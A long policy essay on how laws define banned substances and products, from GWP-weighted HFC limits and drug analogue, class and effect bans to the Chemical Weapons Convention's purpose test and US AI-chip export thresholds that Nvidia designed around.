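Using 1,470 for HFC-134a would raise the R-404A result by less than two points, because the blend contains so little of it. But using NOAA's value of 5,080 for HFC-143a would add more than 300 points. Fixed weights let governments plan decades ahead, but they don't reflect later changes in the science.

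HFO-1234yf is a single compound, so its GWP needs no averaging. It is a hydrofluoroolefin (HFO), made of the same three elements as other HFCs but with a double bond between two of its carbon atoms. The double bond makes it so reactive that it lasts only about 12 days in the air, and NOAA puts its GWP below 1. It isn't listed in Annex F, so it doesn't count toward the amendment's limits.

Suppose a country's baseline is 1,000 tonnes of R-404A, and it must cut that by 85 percent. A cap on the total weight of refrigerants would leave it 150 tonnes of any refrigerant. A cap on warming effect would leave it about 588,000 tonnes of CO₂-equivalent, which it could use in several ways.

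| Refrigerant | GWP | Tonnes allowed, cap by weight | Tonnes allowed, cap by warming effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-404A | 3,922 | 150 | 150 |
| R-410A | 2,088 | 150 | 282 |
| HFC-32 | 675 | 150 | 871 |
| HFO-1234yf | below 1 | 150 | no limit |

Both caps reward companies that fix leaks or design machines that need less gas. But a cap by weight gives an importer no reason to prefer HFC-32 to R-404A, although R-404A causes almost six times as much warming per kilogram. If R-404A cooled more food per kilogram, a cap by weight would encourage its use.

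A cap on warming effect creates a strong incentive to switch gases. Replacing R-404A with the same tonnage of R-410A cuts the total warming effect by 47 percent, more than industrialised countries needed for their 2024 step. In practice the switch takes time, because equipment built for one refrigerant often can't use another.

The cap also avoids a weakness of rules that set a threshold for each product, which is that manufacturers can design products to fall just under it. Since 2017, for example, the European Union has banned refrigerants with a GWP above 150 in new cars. A blend of 10 percent HFC-134a and 90 percent HFO-1234yf has a GWP of about 144, so it would pass. Under Kigali, the HFC-134a in that blend still counts in full toward the cap.

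Neither kind of cap counts the electricity that cooling equipment uses. NOAA estimates that introducing more efficient equipment during the switch to new refrigerants could double the amendment's direct climate benefit.

### HFC-23, the by-product

HFC-23 has the highest GWP in Annex F, and most of it is an unintended by-product of making HCFC-22. Factories make HCFC-22 by adding fluorine to chloroform, but some of the chloroform takes up too much fluorine and becomes HFC-23. Without controls, this yields 1 to 4 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22. Once released, the gas stays in the atmosphere for more than two centuries.

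Phasing down sales does little about a gas that factories produce as an unwanted by-product, so the amendment adds a separate duty to destroy it "to the extent practicable". That phrase is vague, but the fund that helps developing countries comply has assumed that about one kilogram should escape for each tonne of HCFC-22 produced.

Measurements of the air suggest that far more is escaping. In *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3*, Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025) used samples from remote stations to estimate global emissions of 14,200 tonnes (± 700) in 2023. That is 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes more than expected from governments' reports. At the treaty's GWP, the difference is equivalent to about 170 to 190 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Emissions came to about 11 kilograms per tonne of HCFC-22, rather than one.

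For two decades before 2015, measured and reported emissions agreed closely. A gap then opened within about five years, just as a few developing countries reported destroying much more HFC-23. Measurements from the South Korean island of Jeju indicate that eastern China emitted about 5,600 tonnes in 2023, while China reported 900 tonnes for the whole country. That difference accounts for about 40 percent of the global gap. Much of the rest is hard to locate because large regions have no suitable monitoring stations.

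The scientists could not determine the cause of the gap. Factories may be destroying less than they report, or the extra gas may come from an unidentified or underestimated source. They found evidence that much of the reported destruction is real, since the gap is smaller than the amount countries say they have destroyed. Global emissions have also fallen by about a sixth since their peak in 2018–2019.

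Factories are committing a violation if they release gas that they report as destroyed, but if the gas comes from an unknown process, the text may have a gap. Either way, the feedstock exemption helps sustain production of the by-product. Developing countries have roughly halved their production of HCFC-22 for controlled uses since 2012, but their production of it for use as a raw material has risen sharply.

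Giving HFC-23 a high weight does little good when nobody knows how many tonnes to multiply it by. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties meeting in Kigali in November 2026 encouraged governments to share measurements voluntarily and asked for more analysis. They did not agree on any new requirement to measure.

Some HFC-23 also forms in the air from HFO-1234ze(E), which manufacturers use in foams, refrigeration and aerosols. Killen, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Atmospheric fates and global warming potential of HFO-1234ze(E)*, modelled this and found that a small part of the compound ends up as HFC-23, which raises the compound's GWP to about 11. That is still roughly a hundredth of the GWP of the HFCs it replaces, so leaving it out of Annex F does little to weaken the amendment's limit on warming.

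### Trifluoroacetic acid

GWP measures only warming, not other harm from a gas or its breakdown products. Several HFCs and HFOs break down in the air into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA). Rain carries the acid to the ground, where it persists and builds up in water, soil and crops. Many scientists count TFA among the PFAS, or "forever chemicals", which some regulators want to restrict as a group.

*Growth in Production and Environmental Deposition of Trifluoroacetic Acid* (Hart, Hossaini and colleagues, 2026) uses a computer model of the atmosphere to estimate how much trifluoroacetic acid (TFA) fell between 2000 and 2022, and where. The researchers set the concentrations of three HCFCs, six HFCs and four anaesthetic gases to match measurements, then simulated the reactions that turn these gases into TFA. Because nobody knows exactly how readily TFA and the compounds that form it dissolve in cloud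 water, they repeated the simulation with high and low values for solubility.

Deposition more than tripled, from 6,800 tonnes (range 5,900 to 7,600) in 2000 to 21,800 tonnes (18,600 to 25,000) in 2022. By 2022, HFC-134a was the largest source. The model matched the records in two Canadian ice caps well, but it overestimated deposition at a third site, in Svalbard, where seasonal melting may have washed some of the acid away.

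Those totals leave out HFOs, which may matter more in future. A tonne of HFC-134a eventually yields about 100 kilograms of TFA, while a tonne of HFO-1234yf, which has largely replaced it in new European cars, yields about a tonne. When Hart and colleagues added HFO-1234yf to the model, modelled TFA production in 2020 rose by 31 to 187 percent, depending on the emissions estimate, and the results came much closer to measurements of German rain. They also cite a projection that HFO-1234yf could produce 340,000 to 490,000 tonnes of TFA a year by 2050, around 16 to 22 times their total for 2022.

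Scientists disagree about whether this is dangerous, and Khan, Mendes and colleagues (2025) summarise the dispute in *Global modeling of trifluoroacetic acid surface concentration and deposition*. Arp and colleagues argue that TFA meets the conditions for a "planetary boundary threat", a pollutant that could disrupt natural systems worldwide and would be very hard to remove. In experiments, wheat took up a lot of TFA, and TFA made a sandy soil more acidic and reduced the bacteria there. A proposal in Europe would classify TFA as toxic to reproduction.

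However, the UN panel that studies environmental effects for the treaty considers that TFA from replacement chemicals currently poses a "de minimis" risk, meaning one too small to matter. Madronich and colleagues looked at emissions of HFO-1234yf up to 2100 and concluded that harm to ecosystems or people was unlikely. Hart and colleagues accept that current TFA levels in the environment are below the known safe thresholds, but add that the toxicity data are limited.

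Part of the disagreement is about where TFA comes from. Khan and colleagues think its presence in deep ocean water points to a natural source, in which case living things have long coped with some of it. Hart and colleagues cite a review that found too little evidence for a natural source. Another part is about whether TFA will build up over time. In the model, the highest monthly concentration in rain in 2022 was 39 micrograms per litre, in Central Africa. For comparison, Germany's health guideline for drinking water is 10. Rivers and lakes dilute rainwater, but TFA hardly breaks down, so it can also accumulate in them.

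Nobody has shown that TFA does serious harm at today's levels, so it is too early to call HFO-1234yf a regrettable substitution. But the reassuring studies carry less weight because TFA does not break down, which would make a mistake difficult to undo.

### Do manufacturers circumvent substance bans by substitution?

The history of HFCs suggests a general argument against banning substances by name, which is that manufacturers will switch to another harmful substance. The full argument is as follows.

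1. The ozone treaty banned CFCs and HCFCs by name.
2. The ban led manufacturers to adopt HFCs, which it did not cover.
3. HFCs do serious harm.
4. This is the harm that governments wanted the ban to prevent.
5. Bans on other substances will turn out the same way.

Therefore, manufacturers circumvent substance bans by substitution.

The first two premises are sound, although demand for cooling would have raised HFC use somewhat anyway. The claim of serious harm depends mostly on projections that HFC use would keep growing for decades. In 2019, HFCs caused about 10 percent of the warming effect of all the gases in their broader chemical group, and their total effect was less than 1 percent of that of the other long-lived greenhouse gases.

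The argument fails at the fourth premise. Governments banned CFCs to stop ozone loss, and HFCs did not damage the ozone layer, so switching to them was not circumvention. A defender could reply that the treaty had a wider purpose. The Secretariat does say that the parent treaty, the Vienna Convention, justified adding HFCs because it protects health and the environment against adverse effects, but even that justification refers to changes in the climate that affect the ozone layer. The reply works better for American law, because Congress had asked for substitutes that reduced overall risks.

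HCFCs fit the argument better, because they do destroy some ozone, though far less than CFCs, and the parties soon limited them too.

Another objection is that regulators approved the replacements. An agency can approve a product that defeats its own rule, so approval doesn't settle whether anyone circumvented the ban. But it does weaken the comparison with companies that work against a regulator's wishes. The EPA had put HFCs on its safe list, so their makers' behaviour is weak evidence of what a company would do if it had to hide the substitution or argue for it in court. The case is better evidence about regulators, who judged the new gases mainly by their effect on the ozone layer and then, as in *Mexichem*, had trouble reversing their approvals.

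HFCs also did a different kind of harm, warming the climate rather than depleting the ozone layer. They may therefore be a regrettable substitution, which is a failure of foresight more than of drafting. Whether they are depends on whether they are compared with CFCs or with refrigerants that cause less warming, such as ammonia.

The last premise generalises from a single treaty and attributes the problem to the wrong feature of it. If governments in 1987 had banned every gas with an ozone-depleting potential above zero, instead of listing gases by name, HFCs would still have been legal. The Kigali Amendment has the same weakness, because a limit weighted by GWP would favour HFO-1234yf even if TFA proved to be poisonous. The ozone treaty supports a narrower claim, that when a limit targets one harm, manufacturers can comply by adopting something that does a different harm, whether the limit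 lists substances or measures a property.

Governments can correct this later, but the ozone treaty's parties took a long time to do so. The first international limits on HFCs took effect in 2019, 25 years after the EPA first approved the chemicals, and India's limits will not take effect until 2028.

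## Bans on chemical families, effects and purposes

HFC makers sold their gases openly and with a regulator's approval, but sellers of synthetic drugs study the list of banned substances and look for something just outside it. Drug laws are therefore a harder test of how well a definition resists substitution. Legislators have tried several definitions that cover drugs nobody has made yet. Some cover a chemical family, and others cover any substance with a certain effect on the mind. The treaty on chemical weapons defines what it bans by purpose.

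### "Substantially similar"

The US Controlled Substances Act lists drugs in five schedules, with the strictest controls in Schedule I. By the 1980s, underground chemists were making slight changes to listed drugs and selling the results legally. Congress responded in 1986 with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act, which requires courts to treat an "analogue" of a Schedule I or II drug as if it were in Schedule I.

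The Supreme Court quoted the definition in *McFadden v. United States* (2015), which FindLaw reproduces. It has three clauses:

- The substance has a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of a listed drug.
- Its stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect is substantially similar to a listed drug's, or greater.
- The seller claims or intends that it has such an effect.

The US Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act tests effect and purpose as well as chemical structure, although people usually describe it as a family ban. In *McFadden* the government accepted that it had to prove that the substance was similar in structure to a controlled drug, and that it either had a similar effect or was claimed to have one. The Act also applies only to substances "intended for human consumption".

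The law gives no measure of similarity. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal judge in Colorado held it too vague to apply to one drug, partly because scientists had no agreed method of comparing structures. Appeals courts have been less willing to find the law too vague. One ruling, published by Justia, rejected the same kind of challenge and cited similar decisions by other courts. Brisson (2020), in *Ending the Creation of “Legal” Synthetic Drugs*, objects that juries decide difficult questions of chemistry by choosing between rival experts.

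Stephen McFadden supplied "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine, to a video shop in Charlottesville, Virginia. The owner paid him $15 a gram and charged her customers $30 to $70. His labels often carried the words "not for human consumption", or a list of controlled drugs that the product supposedly did not contain. Like the Heatball sellers, McFadden failed to get round the law through labelling, and a jury convicted him on all nine counts.

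The Supreme Court sent the case back because the trial judge had not told the jury to consider what McFadden knew. The government can prove the necessary knowledge by showing either that the seller knew the drug laws covered the substance, even if he did not know what it was, or that he knew the features that make it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the analogue law. The Court added that requiring knowledge reduces the concern about vagueness, because it protects people who commit an offence by accident.

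Chief Justice Roberts thought that knowing a drug's identity should not be enough to convict a defendant who did not know it was controlled. He asked readers which of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, is a controlled substance. Both are also used recreationally, but only hydrocodone is controlled. If readers of Supreme Court opinions have to look that up, a shopkeeper can hardly be expected to know the status of an unlisted powder.

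The *Synthetic Drug Control Act of 2015*, a House bill that Congress didn't pass, would have deleted the word "substantially" and made any one of the three clauses sufficient. That would have made prosecutions much easier but left sellers even less sure of what was illegal.

### Fentanyl as a class

Legislators can write the family's boundary into the law instead of leaving juries to judge how similar a substance is. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) did this for relatives of fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid, in a temporary order of February 2018. Congress made the order permanent in July 2025 through the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025).

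The act defines a class of substances by five kinds of change to the fentanyl molecule. Any substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more of those changes belongs to the class, unless another rule already lists it. The government may publish a list of members, but a substance missing from that list is still illegal if it fits the description. The ozone treaty, by contrast, controls only the substances listed in its annexes.

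A competent chemist can check a structure against this description before making anything, so a class gives fairer warning than "substantially similar" does. The jury also doesn't have to hear arguments about resemblance. But the class contains thousands of chemicals, and nobody knows what many of them do. According to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025), the DEA appears to have been unable to make the class permanent on its own for this reason. Critics say that the definition covers inactive substances while missing dangerous opioids unrelated to fentanyl. Several bills would have created a fast way to remove chemicals from the class if they turned out to be harmless, but the act doesn't include one. It does make research on Schedule I drugs easier, which should reduce one drawback of banning chemicals before anyone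 has studied them.

A 2019 bill would instead have banned a class of opioids that includes morphine and is defined by the molecular reactions behind the drugs' effects. This definition would also have covered opioids from families the drafters had never heard of.

China tried to keep up with fentanyl analogues by banning them one at a time before it controlled them as a class. TalkingDrugs' *Playing whack a mole* counts 25 analogues that the government added to an earlier ban between 2015 and 2019. In April 2019 the government announced control of all "fentanyl-related substances". It describes its definition of that term as accurate and scientific in a white paper translated in Pekingnology's *China's White Paper on Controlling Fentanyl*.

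An official at China's narcotics bureau told China Daily in 2025 that no country had reported seizing fentanyl-family substances from China since the ban. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the direct trade does seem to have shrunk. Much of the business moved to precursors, which the ban on the finished drugs did not cover and from which Mexican groups make fentanyl.

American overdose deaths later fell, and a 2026 article in *Science* linked the decline to a shock in the fentanyl supply, possibly caused by Chinese action on precursors. Liu (2026) advised caution in testimony to Congress. She accepted that Chinese controls may have contributed, alongside wider use of naloxone (a drug that reverses opioid overdoses), better treatment and changes among the cartels.

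### Did sellers move to nitazenes?

Nitazenes are another family of synthetic opioids. DEA's *Nitazenes* explains that drug researchers developed them in the 1950s and that no country ever approved them as medicines. They can be as strong as fentanyl or stronger. Their structure differs from fentanyl's, so the class bans on fentanyl don't apply to them.

Nitazenes have largely replaced fentanyl derivatives in Europe since 2019, according to the *European Drug Report 2026*, the annual review by the EU's drugs agency (EUDA). European authorities detected 380 tablets containing nitazenes in 2022, 23,000 in 2023 and more than 50,000 in 2024. Many imitated prescription painkillers, so users may not have known what they contained. In England and Wales, officials linked nitazenes to 195 deaths in 2024, nearly four times as many as the year before, Reuters reported.

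The timing fits the idea that China's 2019 ban pushed sellers into a new family, but EUDA doesn't say that the ban caused the shift, only that the shift followed it. Western governments were also restricting fentanyl derivatives in those years. The United States fits this explanation less well, because fentanyl never disappeared there and dealers mix nitazenes into it.

The next round offers slightly better evidence. China controlled several nitazenes individually in 2024, and a year later an official said that substitutes for them had already appeared (Wang, 2025, *China to regulate all nitazene-related substances*). China banned the whole family from 1 July 2025. Britain had introduced a generic definition of nitazenes in January 2025, according to the UN's drugs and crime office (UNODC, 2025).

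A third family, the orphines, appeared next. EUDA's *Understanding Europe's drug situation in 2026* (2026) says the increase in reports of them is "likely linked" to the Chinese ban on nitazenes. EUDA's *New health risks for Europeans in a fast-moving drug market* (2026) counts nine new orphines since 2024, and 18 deaths linked to orphines between June 2024 and January 2026.

However, the July 2025 ban can't have started the shift to orphines, because European authorities reported more than five kilograms of orphine powder in 2024. EUDA's *Rapid drug market shifts create new risks and challenge Europe’s preparedness* had earlier warned that China's control of only ten nitazenes might push the market towards other families. Sellers may have been responding to those first controls or anticipating the wider ban, but either way they seem to have had orphines ready before the wider ban took effect.

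Class bans still have some effect. EUDA credits legal controls in Europe and in the source countries with reducing the number of new drugs that appear each year, especially in the families the controls target. After China banned synthetic cannabinoids as a class in 2021, supplies to Europe of the most common ones dropped markedly. There are now signs that some production has moved to Europe, in violation of laws against those drugs there. Meanwhile, semi-synthetic cannabinoids, which chemists make by modifying compounds from the cannabis plant, went on sale as legal alternatives. Authorities had identified 40 of them by the end of 2025.

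A chemical family can dominate the market in new opioids while causing a small share of all drug deaths. EUDA estimates that at least 7,600 people in the EU died from drugs in 2024. Outside some Baltic countries, nitazenes and similar opioids are not prominent in the routine figures, although laboratories may miss some cases.

### Bisphenols and PFAS

Regulators of consumer chemicals have also moved from single substances to groups, though they deal with legal companies that reformulate their products. Bisphenol A (BPA) is used in some plastics, can linings and till receipts, and interferes with hormones. When the EU restricted it in receipts from 2020, many paper makers switched to a related chemical, bisphenol S. In 2023 the EU identified bisphenol S as a substance of very high concern because it is toxic to reproduction and disrupts hormones.

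A regulation adopted in December 2024 therefore bans BPA in materials that touch food, along with any other bisphenol that the EU has classified as hazardous in specified ways. Most products had until July 2026 to comply, and some have until 2028. Little-tested bisphenols escape the ban until regulators classify them, so a manufacturer can still gain time by choosing the least-studied one.

PFAS are a much larger family of long-lasting fluorinated chemicals. Manufacturers used one of them, PFOA, to make non-stick coatings. As evidence of its harm grew, the American company DuPont replaced it with a chemical used in its GenX process. In 2019 the EU also identified the replacement as a substance of very high concern.

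The EU has since widened its targets. In October 2025 it restricted all PFAS in firefighting foams, with transition periods of up to ten years. A much broader proposal, which five European countries submitted in 2023, covers more than 10,000 substances, including refrigerants that break down into TFA. The European Chemicals Agency planned to finish its scientific evaluation by the end of 2026. The European Commission must then propose a restriction, and member states must vote on it.

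Because the family is so large, most of the argument is about exemptions. Manufacturers say they have no good substitute for some PFAS used in medical devices and electronics. The proposal covers all 10,000 substances without needing proof that each one is harmful, so switching from one to another doesn't get round the ban, but companies are left to ask for exemptions one use at a time.

### The British ban by effect

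Britain's *Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* goes further, covering any substance "capable of producing a psychoactive effect in a person who consumes it". A substance has such an effect if it stimulates or depresses the central nervous system and so alters someone's mental functioning or emotional state. This definition doesn't depend on chemical structure, so a seller can't avoid the ban by switching to another chemical family.

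On its own, that definition would ban coffee, so the act exempts caffeine, alcohol, nicotine, tobacco, food and medicines, as well as drugs already controlled under the older Misuse of Drugs Act. Ministers can amend these exemptions. The law therefore still relies on a list, but of exempt substances rather than banned ones. The act forbids making, importing and supplying psychoactive substances for human consumption, with a maximum sentence of seven years. Possession for personal use is an offence only in prisons and other places of custody.

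The government wanted to end the open sale of "legal highs" and what it called a game of "cat and mouse" with their makers. The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) examined the results after two and a half years. Its researchers had no comparison group because the ban applied to the whole country at once. The government also moved some of the most common drugs to the older act during that period.

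The act's clearest success was in reducing sales in shops. Six months after it took effect, police forces reported that 31 "head shops" (shops selling drug paraphernalia and legal highs) had closed and 332 retailers had stopped selling the drugs. Some shops closed in anticipation; one officer said 14 of the 24 in his area had closed before the police could deliver a warning letter. In Northern Ireland, shops had already stopped selling the drugs after the authorities used consumer protection rules against them.

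Use fell considerably among adults, mostly because fewer people aged 16 to 24 took the drugs. The review found no significant change among children under 16 and no apparent effect on the use of nitrous oxide (laughing gas). In English prisons and other secure settings, the number of adults in treatment for these drugs rose by a third, from 3,609 to 4,816, in the year the act came in.

The evidence on harm is mixed. Doctors' telephone enquiries to the National Poisons Information Service about new drugs were already falling before the act, from 669 two years before it to 464 the year before, and then dropped to 143 in the year after. A study of 22 hospitals found new drugs in a smaller share of severely poisoned patients after the act and conventional drugs in a larger share, which suggests that some users switched.

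Deaths from new psychoactive substances fell in England and Wales and rose significantly in Scotland. The Office for National Statistics counted 123 in 2016 and 61 in 2017, according to The Week's *What are legal highs and has the government ban worked?*. Its category includes some drugs that were illegal long before the act, so the Home Office used its own narrower count. In Scotland, many of the additional deaths involved etizolam, a sedative that people often took with opiates. A law that applied in both places can't easily explain opposite trends, so local drug markets probably mattered more.

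New drugs also kept arriving. The Home Office suggested in its review that chemists still had a reason to avoid the Misuse of Drugs Act, which carries heavier penalties, and that many were designing for foreign markets anyway. The campaign group Transform, in *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), read the review as an admission of "extensive failure", because the trade had moved to street dealers and the cat-and-mouse game had continued. The Home Office itself concluded that the Psychoactive Substances Act had achieved most of its main aims.

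The two sides disagree more about the act's purpose than about the facts. The act closed the legal gap, because a street dealer selling a brand-new powder now breaks the law, whereas a shopkeeper selling the same powder in 2015 might not have. That is an improvement if the police can catch the dealers, or if having to buy from one puts customers off. The act did little for homeless people and prisoners, who were less likely to be put off.

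### Proving an effect

When a ban is defined by effect, a prosecutor has to show that a seized powder affects the mind. In Britain, a forensic laboratory matches the substance to a reference sample. If government scientists have already tested that compound in vitro (in laboratory glassware), they provide statements and an expert witness. If the compound is new, the police have to decide whether a prosecution justifies commissioning the test. The law firm Mills & Reeve noted that the wide definition could make it difficult to establish whether a particular drug was psychoactive.

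Some defendants argued that laboratory results did not prove that synthetic cannabinoids could affect a person's mind, but Crown Court judges found that the drugs in those cases fell within the act. Others argued that nitrous oxide was exempt because hospitals use it as an anaesthetic. In *R v Chapman* (2017) the Court of Appeal held that the exemption depends on the particular product, and that canisters made for other uses and sold purely for recreation were not medicines. A year later, in *R v Rochester*, it confirmed that the gas is psychoactive.

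The government won these arguments, and by the time of the review it had brought roughly 270 prosecutions. Even so, it has kept moving important drugs to the older act, which has harsher penalties and makes possession an offence. It added nitrous oxide by name in 2023 and nitazenes as a family in 2025, although the ban by effect would have covered the supply of both.

### The general purpose criterion

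The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and has 193 member countries. Its negotiators couldn't ban every poisonous substance, because industry depends on many of them. Chlorine, for example, was one of the first chemical weapons of the First World War, but it also disinfects drinking water.

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a general purpose criterion, which bans a whole category of things unless somebody holds them for a permitted purpose. Its definition of chemical weapons includes all toxic chemicals and their precursors "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", as long as the types and quantities are consistent with those purposes. A toxic chemical is any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against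 chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

The convention also has three schedules of named chemicals and families. These determine what governments have to declare and which plants inspectors visit routinely, but they do not define what is banned. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk. Chlorine is in none of the schedules, yet investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty, treated its use in Syria as a chemical attack. They concluded in 2023 that there were reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine cylinders on Douma in 2018, killing 43 people.

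The Novichoks, families of nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed in secret, were a test of this design. The schedules did not list them when somebody used one against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. If the ban had covered only the chemicals in the schedules, the attackers' government could have argued that the agent was legal. Under the general purpose criterion, it was a chemical weapon as soon as somebody made it to poison people.

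In November 2019 the parties added Novichok families to Schedule 1, the first time they had ever changed the schedules. This did not make the agents any more illegal. It required governments to declare them and brought them under the one-tonne limit. The change took effect in June 2020. That August somebody poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny, and the OPCW found a nerve agent in his samples that resembled the newly listed ones but was not on the schedules. So even the expanded list had an edge, and an agent from just beyond it turned up within three months. The convention still banned it. (Russia denied responsibility for both poisonings.)

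### Proving a purpose

The criterion's main weakness is that somebody has to prove what a chemical is for. The words "types and quantities" help, because inspectors can compare a stock with its supposed use. A month's supply of an ingredient is unremarkable in a pesticide factory, but the same stock needs explaining in a country without a pesticide industry. Comparing them works less well for small amounts, because an assassin needs very little nerve agent and a defence laboratory may lawfully make some to test gas masks.

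Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another country, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years. A government that accuses another of a hidden purpose risks being wrong in public or revealing how it got its information.

States can also stretch the purposes that the treaty permits, such as law enforcement. In 2002, Russian forces ended a theatre siege in Moscow by pumping in an aerosol that contained fentanyl derivatives, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia could describe this as law enforcement. It was not until 2021 that the treaty's members voted, over Russia's opposition, that law enforcement does not include aerosols of drugs that act on the central nervous system.

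A definition this broad also covers cases nobody had in mind. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), federal prosecutors had charged a Pennsylvania woman under the US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. She had smeared irritating chemicals on a rival's car door, letterbox and doorknob, and the rival suffered a minor thumb burn. Read literally, the law applied because she had used toxic chemicals for a purpose that was plainly not peaceful. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction, and most of the justices reasoned that Congress had not meant to turn a local assault into a chemical weapons case.

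### Comparing the definitions

Imagine that a company wants to sell a powder that no law names. The table shows how the company's position changes with the definition.

| Definition | How it could get round the ban | What it can check in advance | What a prosecutor has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family with a written boundary | Use another family | The structure | The structure |
| "Substantially similar" family | Change the structure until experts disagree | Expert opinion | Similarity, plus effect or claim |
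| Effect | Fit an exemption | Test results, if a test exists | The effect |
| Purpose | Give a believable permitted use | Its own plans | What it intended |

(Criminal cases usually require proof of some knowledge as well.)

Bans lower in the table are harder to get round by substitution, and violations are generally harder to prove. Fair warning doesn't follow the same order. A purpose test gives an honest company clear warning because the company knows its own plans, although it can't be sure that an inspector will believe them. A ban on a vaguely defined family gives the least warning of the four, since two experts may give the company opposite answers and it won't know which was right until a jury decides.

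Difficulty of proof matters more when the suspect is a government with a real chemical industry than when it is a street dealer. Dealers rarely have a plausible innocent explanation for their stock, so police mainly need time and laboratory funding to prove effect or purpose. Such a government has many innocent explanations, and no outside court can easily make it hand over its records.

Britain and the convention's members now both combine a broad definition with a narrower list. Under the broad definition, a new substance is never legal merely because it is new. Police officers and inspectors use the list for routine checks, and it can be incomplete without creating a legal gap.

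## Performance limits on chips, cars and missiles

A broad ban by effect or purpose is hard to get round, but somebody has to prove the effect or purpose. With a performance limit, an inspector should only have to measure the product and compare the result with a number, but manufacturers have found ways to meet the number while keeping the ability that worried the government. Some redesigned their products around features that the limit left out, and at least one met the number only during the test. Governments have also argued for years over what the correct measurement was.

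### How American rules score a chip

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips for training AI models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports, feared that China would use them to design weapons and plan military operations. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once, and the American company Nvidia designs most of them.

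The main number in the rules is a score called "total processing performance" (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts that as two operations, so the formula includes a factor of 2. TPP is therefore trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers that the chip multiplies.

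The bit length is there because chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. Nvidia's data sheet for the A100, a chip from 2020, gives 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The score comes out the same either way:

312 × 16 = 4,992

624 × 8 = 4,992

If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. The exporter also has to ignore "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros and lets manufacturers advertise doubled speeds. The A100's successor, the H100, performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. That is more than three times the 2022 limit of 4,800, which the A100 barely exceeded.

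### The A800 and the H800

The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 and its links to other chips could carry at least 600 gigabytes a second. Link speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

Nvidia therefore had to change only one of the two. In November 2022, a month after the rule, it announced the A800, an A100 with its link slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 followed in 2023. It was an H100 with its link slowed from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second and nearly all of its capacity for high-precision arithmetic removed, which scientific simulations need but AI training hardly uses. Both chips kept the full TPP of the originals.

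The slower links were a modest handicap. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in roughly two months. V3 performed about as well as leading American models of late 2024 on many tests. DeepSeek's engineers reorganised the work so that chips exchanged data while they calculated. They set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, about 15 percent, to manage that traffic, though they would probably have needed some of these on unrestricted chips too.

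The Bureau of Industry and Security conceded in October 2023 that some chips outside the original limits offered "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. Nvidia had openly circumvented the rule. The drafting error was small, since the rule would have covered both Nvidia chips if it had said "or" instead of "and".

### Performance density and the H20

The October 2023 revision dropped link speed from the definition, as the National Law Review explained, so a TPP of 4,800 was now enough on its own. That caught the A800 and the H800. The bureau also anticipated that buyers might split the work among many weaker chips, and added a second measure:

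performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip in square millimetres

(Only the parts of the chip made with modern transistor designs count towards the area.)

Cutting an A100 in half would make two chips with a TPP of 2,496 each, far below the 4,800 threshold. But their density would still be about 6.0, and the strictest tier of the rule also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Cutting the A100 into quarters would work, because each piece would have a TPP of 1,248 and the rule doesn't cover chips below 1,600. The buyer would then have to connect four times as many chips, which costs money and wastes time on communication between them.

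A second, milder tier covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, meets neither definition. According to widely reported specifications, it performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under 2,400. Its density is 2.9, below 3.2, because Nvidia built it from the same large piece of silicon as the H100, about 814 square millimetres, and disabled most of the arithmetic capacity.

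| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 |

The last column shows memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read from its own memory. Neither version of the rule limited it, and the H20 reads faster than the H100. The H20 also has the full link speed that the A800 and H800 lacked, because the second version of the rule no longer limited link speed.

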